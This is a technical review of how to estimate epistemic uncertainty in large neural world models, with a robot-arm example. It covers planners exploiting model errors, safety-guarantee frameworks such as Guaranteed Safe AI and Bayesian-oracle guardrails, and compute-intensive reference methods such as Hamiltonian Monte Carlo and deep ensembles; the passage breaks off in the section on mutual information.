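# Scalable epistemic uncertainty for large neural world models

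## World models and two kinds of uncertainty

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations from a history and a sequence of actions. A robot with a world model can compare several courses of action before carrying one out, and developers can train or test its control software on predicted experience, which costs less than real trials. The largest world models are neural networks with tens of billions of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A neural network returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that prediction can look as definite as any other.

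Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Some proposals for proving AI systems safe need a world model that outputs this uncertainty along with its predictions. The standard ways to measure it are to train several copies of the network separately and compare their predictions, or to work with a probability distribution over all the weights. Both take too much compute at billions of parameters, and researchers have proposed a range of approximations that need less.

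### Inputs, outputs and main designs

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, trace the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which contained an extra module for predicting future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the modern version as a probability distribution

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a_t$ for the action at time $t$, $o_{t+1}$ for the next observation and $r_t$ for a reward, if the task has one. The state $s_t$ is an internal summary of what the system has observed and done so far. The model usually has to infer it, because cameras and other sensors rarely capture the whole situation.

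Take a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, standing at a table with a mug on it. The task is to lift the mug and put it on a shelf. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, ran tasks of this kind (grasping, lifting, pick-and-place) on a Franka arm, a common research robot. Their world model takes in recent camera images, the arm's own position and the commanded actions, such as a small movement of the hand or a closing of the gripper. A separate network with fixed weights first turns each image into features, a grid of number lists that describe its patches. The world model then computes the features of the next image:

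$$\hat z_{t+1} = g_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, q_{\le t}),$$

with $z$ for the features and $q$ for the arm's position. Feeding $\hat z_{t+1}$ back in as if it were a real observation gives $\hat z_{t+2}$, and so on. A multi-step forecast of this kind is a rollout.

RoboJEPA, for example, predicts the future in a learned feature space without generating an image, which saves a good deal of computation. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2, an earlier model of the same family, takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes.

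Recurrent latent models compress each observation into a short code and carry a memory forward from step to step. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe the third generation of Dreamer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Its memory, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, is a function of the previous memory, code and action, and the model samples the next code, $z_t$, from a distribution that depends on $h_t$.

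Action-conditioned video diffusion models take a robot's actions as input and generate a video of the future by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) has a mode that works this way, and Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), applies a related method to compressed video. Many developers now adapt a general video generator. *Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to build the robot model Dianjing, because a generator given only the instruction "grasp the object" can produce a success, a missed contact or no movement at all, and a world model has to predict which of these a particular movement causes.

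| System | Design | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, third generation | Recurrent latent | 12 million to 400 million | Hafner and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | Feature-space predictor | 1.2 billion (image encoder) | *From Generation to Simulation* |
| RoboJEPA | Feature-space predictor | 22 million to 8 billion (predictor only) | Zholus and colleagues |
| Dreamer 4 | Video diffusion | 2 billion | Hafner and colleagues |
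| Dianjing | Video diffusion | 33 billion, of which 114 million trained on robot data | Wang and colleagues |
| Cosmos 3 | Video diffusion | 4, 16 and 64 billion | *Cosmos 3* |

Each layer of Cosmos 3 has one set of weights for language and visual reasoning and another for generation. Only part of its 64 billion parameters is therefore used to predict video, so the totals are not quite comparable. Recurrent models have stayed small. The larger of two configurations in *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026), for example, has 193 million parameters.

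Zholus and colleagues found that larger models succeeded more often on the real robot, and that versions with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after a grasp and dropped the object. A method of measuring uncertainty that works only on small networks would therefore exclude the models people have most reason to use.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.5 that the mug stays in the gripper when the arm lifts it. That probability can have two causes.

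In the first case, the training data contain thousands of lifts of this mug with this grip, and the mug slipped in half of them. Whether it slips depends on a trace of moisture that the camera cannot resolve. Another thousand lifts would only confirm the probability of 0.5. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and remains however much data is gathered.

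In the second case, the mug has a coating that appears nowhere in the training data. The data fit two hypotheses equally well: the coating grips like rubber and the mug always stays, or it is slick and the mug always slips. The best available prediction is again 0.5, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a single trial lift would show which hypothesis is true.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. With a well-studied slippery mug, the operator can accept the odds or choose another grip. With the unknown coating, it makes sense to test first, ask a person, or leave the mug alone. The pattern of failures also differs. If the arm lifts ten of the well-studied mugs, the chance that all ten slip is 1 in 1,024. For ten mugs with the unknown coating, it is 1 in 2, because the same gap in knowledge affects every lift. Treating those lifts as independent would understate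 the chance that all ten slip by a factor of about 500.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model can observe. A moisture sensor in the fingertips would make part of the slipping predictable, so a model with that sensor could learn to reduce uncertainty that is aleatoric for a model with only a camera.

None of the three designs separates the two kinds of uncertainty on its own. RoboJEPA is deterministic and returns one set of features with no probabilities. Its training minimises the absolute difference between predicted and actual features. When two futures are equally likely, any point between them minimises that loss, so the output may correspond to neither. *VJEPA* (2026) describes the existing planning systems in this family as uniformly deterministic and proposes a probabilistic version, which has so far been tested only at small scale. Recurrent latent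 models and diffusion models produce random samples, so an operator could draw a hundred futures and count the slips. But the count reflects randomness as represented by one particular set of weights. For the unknown coating, those weights might produce no slips, fifty or a hundred, depending on chance differences in training.

### Prior, posterior and averaging over the posterior

Bayesian statistics gives lack of knowledge a mathematical form by treating the weights themselves as uncertain. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over models or weights before anyone has looked at the training data $D$. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the distribution after the data have entered the calculation. Bayes' rule connects them:

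$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

Compared with the prior, the posterior assigns more probability to settings of the weights $\theta$ that made the observed data likely, and less to the others. Where the data provide little information, as with the new coating, many settings that make different predictions keep a substantial share of the probability.

To predict an outcome $y$ from an input $x$ (here the history and the planned actions), the Bayesian procedure averages the predictions of all these settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

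$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

The average alone still gives 0.5 in both mug examples. What distinguishes them is how far the individual predictions lie from the average, and the variance of $y$ splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

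where $\theta$ follows the posterior. Let $y$ be 1 if the mug stays and 0 if it slips. The total variance is 0.25 both times. For the well-studied mug every plausible $\theta$ predicts 0.5, so the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. For the unknown coating half of the posterior predicts 1 and half predicts 0, and the terms change places.

Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. If the chance of holding is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, the average remains 0.5, and the variance of 0.25 divides into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. One successful lift then raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted chance that the next lift holds from 0.5 to 0.82.

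The integral is a sum of two terms when there are two hypotheses, but for a neural network it runs over billions of dimensions and nobody can compute it exactly. Ordinary training replaces the integral with one term, for a single setting of the weights, which makes the epistemic part zero by construction.

### Why planning makes model error worse

A world model only predicts what would follow from an action, and a separate procedure, the planner, chooses the action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep the two separate: a failure may come from the predictions or from the objective and the search, and the remedies differ.

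For the arm, the planner receives a photograph of the mug on the shelf, encoded as goal features $z_g$. It looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose rollout ends closest to them:

$$a^\star_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \left\lVert \hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \right\rVert_1 .$$

The cross-entropy method is a widely used search procedure. In a typical configuration, it draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and centres the next round of draws on those, for 30 rounds in total. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot then executes only the first action, takes a new image and plans again. One decision can thus take 9,000 rollouts, and any extra computation for measuring uncertainty is repeated in every rollout that needs an estimate.

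The search also favours action sequences whose cost the model underestimates. The predicted cost of a sequence is its true cost plus an error, $\hat c(a) = c(a) + e(a)$. A low $\hat c$ can mean that the sequence is good or that $e$ is strongly negative, and the planner cannot tell which. If 1,000 sequences are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the one with the lowest predicted cost will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average. With 100 sequences the figure is about 2.5. A model that is unbiased over all the candidates is therefore biased on the one that the robot executes, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. In practice the errors also grow, because the search can drift towards unfamiliar inputs. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimising actions can favour such inputs where the predictions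 are mistakenly optimistic.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a planner ends up with a plan that succeeds only in the model's prediction. They ran planners on three published world models and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. On 148 problems that involved steering through a door in a wall, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling up to round 30, the planner's usual limit. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

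Limiting the actions to the range of the training data did not fix the problem. On a task of moving a cube with an arm, only 3% of the actions were outside that range before the limit was applied, and the rate of lost problems stayed at 16% afterward. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar actions were enough to make the model's predictions wrong. Tian and colleagues also could not reliably identify the failing plans from the model's own predictions. On the wall task, the predicted cost separated failures from successes with an accuracy score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best of several novelty scores reached 0.56.

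The wall result somewhat overstates the danger because the published training data for that task contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and the planner exploited this flaw. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached a success rate of 0.82. Six of the 13 combinations lost at most 8% of their solved problems. Planners commonly exploit model errors, but the severity varies greatly with the model and the task.

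Theory suggests that better training will not remove model exploitation altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is better than another in reality but worse according to the model. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the learned model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem shows only that such a pair of policies exists, not that a planner will find it or that the loss will be large. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to avoid exploitation.

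One remedy is to keep the search near familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions around those of an existing control policy, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, limit each action to a set number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, so that rollouts stay within what the world model has learned. Another remedy is to add a penalty for epistemic uncertainty, so that the planner minimises $\hat c(a) + \lambda\, u(a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's epistemic uncertainty about the outcome and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The planner would then choose a grasp beside the mug only if the grasp scored well and also fell within what the model has learned.

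But $u$ is an estimate too, and the planner's search will exploit its errors just as it exploits those of $\hat c$. A version of $u$ that takes little compute might agree with one that takes much more on nearly every recorded lift, yet still be too low for the few unusual movements that the planner chooses. Anyone who bases a safety argument on a method that uses less compute therefore has to ask how much its estimates differ from those of the more compute-intensive method, and whether they differ in the cases the argument depends on.

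## What safety arguments assume about the uncertainty

Safety arguments use uncertainty estimates as premises. Suppose the mug is full of hot coffee and a person stands near the table. The operator wants to show that the chance of a spill on that person stays below 1 in 100 for every movement the planner picks. The world model's prediction may be wrong, so the operator also has to assume something about how far or how often it is wrong. Published arguments make different versions of this assumption, and an estimate can satisfy one version but not another.

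### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the arm, the specification might be that no coffee lands on a person. A verifier takes the model, the specification and the AI's policy, and produces either a proof that the policy meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

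The verifier's result holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a task of 50 steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 gives about 95%, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives about 60%. A method that reports a tenth of the real error rate could make a 60% guarantee look like a 95% one. The bound $\epsilon$ must also hold for the steps this policy takes, not only for recorded lifts.

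The framework calls for a world model that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty covers cases where one can attach a probability to each alternative, as a posterior does. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers cases where one can list the alternatives but has no sound basis for their probabilities. The formal definition makes room for both by treating the world model as a function

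$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. If the set has one element, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. The usual name for a larger set is a credal set.

The main example is human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. They suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities. The person near the table might stand still, step back or reach for the mug, and the verifier would have to check that the specification holds in each case.

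The two treatments can give very different answers. For the mug with the unknown coating, averaging the two hypotheses gives a 0.5 chance of slipping, while the worst case in a credal set is 1. With a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately from different random seeds, an operator can either average the members' predictions or require that an action be safe according to every member.

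Dalrymple and colleagues describe a six-level scale for world models, on which a trained black-box simulator such as RoboJEPA or Cosmos 3 is one level above having no world model. The next levels use causal models that people can test or audit. Because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible, Dalrymple and colleagues hope to use approximations that improve with more compute. They also recommend monitoring the system in operation and switching to a trusted backup controller if observations contradict the model.

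### The Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a verifier could bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which model of the world is correct. A guardrail would use this bound to check each action in advance and block it if the risk may be too high. It uses a set of theories. Each theory $\tau$ is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about the data and assigns a probability of harm to each action.

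Suppose there are three hypotheses about the mug's coating:

| Coating | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbery | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Smooth | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Slick | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |

The products add up to a risk of about 0.012, most of which comes from the slick coating. If an approximation that needs less compute omits the slick coating and rescales the other two weights to sum to one, the risk becomes $(0.0009 + 0.0008)/0.98 \approx 0.0017$, about a seventh of the full value. A guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would block the lift under the full posterior but allow it under the shortened one. Yet the approximation keeps 98% of the posterior weight and would do very well on most tests.

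Even the full average can be too low. If the coating really is slick, the risk is 0.5, more than 40 times the average. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. An average of the members' estimates can drown out that person's warning, whereas the most pessimistic estimate cannot understate the risk. But some theories are too implausible to deserve a veto. The proposed compromise is to search for a theory that is cautious but still plausible:

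$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D),$$

where $H = 1$ means that harm occurs and $x$ is the action in its context. The probability of harm under $\tilde\tau$ is the bound. In the example, the slick coating has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5. If that hypothesis is missing, the rubbery coating narrowly wins and the bound falls to 0.001. The same omission that makes the average 7 times too low makes this bound 500 times too low.

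The bound provably holds after enough data if the true theory $\tau^*$ belongs to a countable set of theories, has nonzero prior probability, and generates the observations independently from one fixed distribution. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for a robot, because its earlier results influence its later actions.

A second theorem drops independence. It rests on the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The guardrail goes through the theories from the most to the least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, its own weight included. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the kept set $I^\alpha$ always contains the true theory with probability at least $1-\delta$, and then

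$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

With equal priors of 1/3 for the three coatings and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.017. The slick coating makes up 0.02 of the total, so it stays, and the bound is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the slick coating would drop out, and the bound would be 0.01.

Guaranteeing safety this way can make the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 10 options and an explosion ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold. There were 1,024 theories with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. For values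 in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior.

Large networks make the condition on the prior far harder to meet. If every setting of 2 billion 16-bit weights counts as a theory, a uniform prior gives each theory a probability of $2^{-32{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and a threshold below that excludes practically nothing. The network may also have no setting that matches reality. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the closest overall fit, which can still be wrong about a rare accident.

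Bengio and colleagues list three open problems, which are how to estimate the posterior, how to find a cautious theory at run time, and what effect approximation errors have. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator, which is the same problem as a planner exploiting errors in $u$.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could be used, among other things, as a guardrail of this type. One part generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Another part, a neural network trained largely on data simulated with those theories, estimates the average of their predictions. To check an action by another AI, the system estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of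 a safety rule, and blocks the action if this probability is too high.

Bengio and colleagues propose a posterior over causal theories, which they contrast with the posterior over network weights that most earlier work in Bayesian deep learning tried to represent. Even an accurate, low-compute approximation to a weight posterior would therefore be only a substitute for what they propose.

They acknowledge the danger of missing a hypothesis. They compare training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where a mountain's height stands for the probability of the theories there. The mapmaker can't be sure of finding every mountain without visiting every spot. As a partial remedy, they suggest supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates. For smaller errors, they suggest putting a confidence interval around the estimated probability of harm and using a stricter threshold when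 the interval is wide. That helps if the estimate for the slick coating is somewhat off, but an interval computed only from the rubbery and smooth coatings could be narrow and still miss the danger.

### Calibrated models in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. The model-based kind uses a learned world model for much of the practice. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, assume a model that returns a mean prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$ for each pair $x$ of a state and an action. The model is calibrated if there are numbers $\beta_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

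$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\, \sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } t,$$

where $f$ is the true dynamics and $t$ counts the rounds of learning. The inequality defines a band around the mean prediction, and every function inside the band counts as a plausible model. The condition concerns single steps only, so nobody has to calibrate whole rollouts.

Assuming that $|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ at every input is much stronger than assuming good average coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. $\beta_t$ has to be at least as large as the highest value of $|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|/\sigma_t(x)$ anywhere, but researchers can measure this ratio only where they know the true outcome. If a method that uses little compute understates $\sigma_t$ by a factor of 5 everywhere, a fivefold increase in $\beta_t$ corrects the error. If $\sigma_t$ is accurate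 on most inputs but 100 times too low on a few, $\beta_t$ may have to grow a hundredfold for all of them, which makes the interval too wide to permit most actions. If $\sigma_t$ is zero at a point where the model is wrong, no value of $\beta_t$ satisfies the bound.

Gaussian processes, which derive predictions and uncertainties from the similarity between inputs, provably satisfy the condition if the true dynamics meet a formal regularity requirement, but they are hard to scale to images. Neural networks are not calibrated in general, so Curi and colleagues suggest recalibrating them. But recalibration on held-out data corrects average coverage on similar inputs and cannot establish the inequality for unfamiliar ones. Standard conformal methods guarantee average coverage but have the same limitation.

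As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use a version of the condition that they credit to Rothfuss and colleagues (2023) to keep a system safe while it learns. In its simplest form, their rule accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}} J_c(\pi, f') \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of plausible models, $J_c$ is the expected total cost (for example, the number of collisions) and $d$ is the limit. If the true dynamics lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the real expected cost cannot exceed the limit either. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint holds in every episode. The proof assumes regular dynamics, Gaussian noise and a starting set of policies that are already safe.

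For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the band with an ensemble of recurrent latent models, so the plausible set contains only the few models in the ensemble instead of infinitely many functions. The true dynamics are very unlikely to match one of these models exactly, so the theorem no longer applies, though the rule still works as a heuristic. With Gaussian processes on two simple control tasks, the algorithm incurred no safety costs during learning, while a version that used only the mean prediction was unsafe. On the image tasks, the algorithm violated the constraints much less than earlier methods did, after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations were not counted.

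*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) evaluates each policy in every member of a similar ensemble and uses the most pessimistic result. It adds a log-barrier, a term that increasingly penalises a policy as its predicted cost approaches the limit. On three simulated navigation tasks, this algorithm was the only one of three that stayed within the limit throughout training, while the other two took about 1.5 million steps to reach it. The method assumes that the true model is in the plausible set, but the paper notes that this is hard to verify in many real settings and that a theoretical guarantee is practically impossible in general. The constraint applies to the expected total cost, so it does not rule out every dangerous state.

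### The uncertainty penalty of MOPO

Sometimes an operator has only recorded data and cannot let a policy experiment. For this case, *MOPO* (2020) trains the policy inside a learned model and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a).$$

A planner that minimises $\hat c(a) + \lambda u(a)$ applies the same idea to costs. The theory requires $u$ to be an upper bound on the model's one-step error,

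$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where $T$ is the real distribution of the next state, $\hat T$ is the model's prediction of it and $d$ is a measure of the distance between them. The factor $\lambda$ converts one-step errors into their effect on later rewards. A policy's return in the penalised model is then never higher than its return in reality, so a policy that does well in training will do at least as well in use.

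*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate the error itself, because $T$ is unknown, and concludes that one can only try to find an upper bound. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the original work gives no specific penalty that is provably large enough. Outside the data, a provably sufficient penalty would have to be on the order of the largest total reward that a policy could collect. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that total is 100, so the penalty for a single unfamiliar step would be about 100. Such a penalty is safe, but it effectively bans leaving the data and no longer distinguishes a slightly unfamiliar grasp from a reckless one.

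*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that, in practice, researchers use ensemble heuristics in place of a true bound. In the original version, each member predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and $u$ is the largest of the standard deviations, which estimate aleatoric uncertainty. If half the members predict with zero standard deviation that the mug holds and the other half that it slips, the penalty is zero even though the members disagree completely. Later variants measure the disagreement directly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty in that form.

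*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO should in theory produce only safe improvements over the recorded behaviour if its uncertainty is well calibrated and $\lambda$ is well chosen, but that in practice it often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it. An uncertainty estimate that is too weak to support a guarantee can therefore still make the policy worse.

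### Ranking, bounding and keeping dangerous hypotheses

Some uses of uncertainty require only a ranking of inputs by risk, others a bound on the error, and others a posterior that retains unlikely but dangerous hypotheses.

| Requirement | Typical use | Errors that do little harm | Errors that defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank inputs by risk | Asking a person, switching to a backup, choosing what to explore | A wrong scale, if it is the same for all inputs | A risky input that looks familiar |
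| Bound the error | Calibrated models, the MOPO penalty | Overestimates, apart from lost performance | A bound that is too low where the policy goes |
| Keep dangerous hypotheses | The Bayesian oracle, Scientist AI | Rough weights for harmless hypotheses | A dangerous hypothesis that disappears |

Dividing a valid bound by 10 preserves the ranking but may make the bound invalid, while a very large constant is a valid bound but provides no ranking. The algorithm of As and colleagues uses the same $\sigma$ as both a ranking and a bound. It explores safe policies with high uncertainty in order to learn, which requires only a ranking, and it limits the predicted cost, which requires a bound.

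Losing a hypothesis can also reverse the ranking of two actions by risk. Suppose another way of moving the mug has a 0.005 chance of harm whatever the coating. It is safer than the lift under the full posterior (0.005 against 0.012), but looks more dangerous once the slick-coating hypothesis is lost (0.005 against 0.0017).

Getting the mean and variance right is also not enough. Across the three coatings, the probability of harm has a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.070. The posterior gives a 2 in 100 chance that this probability is at least 0.5. A Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a chance of roughly one in a trillion, because 0.5 is seven standard deviations above the mean.

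All these arguments assume an ideal posterior or a valid bound, and even a full deep ensemble only approximates them. Even if its members were exact, independent draws from the posterior, five members would miss the slick coating with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90%. If one of the five did represent it, that hypothesis would get a weight of 1/5 and the estimated risk would jump to about 0.10. It would take 149 members to include the slick coating at least once with 95% probability. Real members come from training runs with different random seeds, and nothing ensures that these runs arrive at each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. A method that needs less compute but perfectly reproduces a five-member ensemble would omit the same hypotheses.

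## The expensive methods and how closeness to them is measured

Researchers judge low-compute estimates of epistemic uncertainty mainly against two compute-intensive methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and deep ensembles. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior over the weights and would reproduce it exactly if it could run forever. A deep ensemble needs far less compute but corresponds less closely to the posterior. For a large world model, even an ensemble usually takes too much compute.

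### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The method treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of height

$$U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. Settings of the weights with high posterior probability lie in the valleys. One iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian, which amounts to giving the ball a push.
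2. Follow the ball for many small steps of size $\epsilon$, each of which updates $r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$, then $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon r$, then $r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$ again.
3. Compute the energy $E = U(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ before and after. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old one.

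A perfectly simulated ball would conserve energy, so any change in $E$ comes from the finite step size, and the third step corrects for it. Each iteration yields one sample of the weights. Over a long enough run, the share of samples in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. For this reason, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the method as a principled reference for approximations that need less compute.

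Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, list three sources of error in a finite run: the chain of samples may still be near its improbable starting point, the steps have a finite size, and the number of samples is limited. Accepting or rejecting each move removes the error from step size, but larger networks then need smaller steps to keep the same acceptance rate. A neural network's posterior also has many separate regions of high probability, and a single chain explores too few of them. Finally, each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, while ordinary training updates the weights after each small batch.

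### Deep ensembles and the cost of five members

The $K$ members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, but their random seeds give them different initial weights and a different order of examples. Developers then average the predictions. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the result as an approximate posterior,

$$q(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta(\theta - \theta_k),$$

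where $\delta$ places all the probability on a single point. The members tend to settle in different valleys, which a single chain rarely manages. But each member gets a weight of $1/K$ however wide or deep its valley is, so the weights of the hypotheses need not resemble the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, consider deep ensembles a valid posterior approximation only in special cases.

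Jordahn and colleagues tested three ways of replacing each point in an ensemble with a small distribution around it, using image, text and molecular data and ensembles of up to 20 members. In the larger ensembles, the plain version generally gave better predictions on familiar kinds of data. The extended versions did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but often did worse on familiar data as a result.

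To get a sense of the computation involved, suppose the robot arm's world model has 10 billion parameters and trains on one trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide images and text. Training a typical network takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and prediction takes about 2. Suppose also that a predicted image has 256 tokens, that an accelerator chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and that the planner runs 9,000 rollouts of five steps for each decision.

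| | One model | Five members |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Training time on 1,000 accelerators | 42 hours | 208 hours |
| Memory for 16-bit weights | 20 GB | 100 GB |
| Training memory at 16 bytes per parameter, members trained in parallel | 160 GB | 800 GB |
| Compute per planning decision (operations) | $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
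| Time per decision on one accelerator | 10 minutes | 48 minutes |

With five times the hardware, the members can run in parallel and a decision takes no longer than before. The operator could also save compute by planning with one member and running the other four only on the 30 best sequences from the last round. That adds 600 predictions to 45,000, or about 1%. But by then the search may have discarded the well-understood movements in favour of ones that exploit the first member's errors. The operator could reject those but would have no alternatives left. Neither option reduces the compute needed for training.

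### Mutual information

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises how much they differ. For outcomes that fall into categories, the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction and the model:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x, D) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

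$H$ is entropy, a measure of total uncertainty in units called nats. The formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the well-studied mug, every plausible model predicts a 0.5 chance of slipping, so both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. For the mug with the unknown coating, each model's prediction is certain, so the second term is zero and the mutual information is 0.69.

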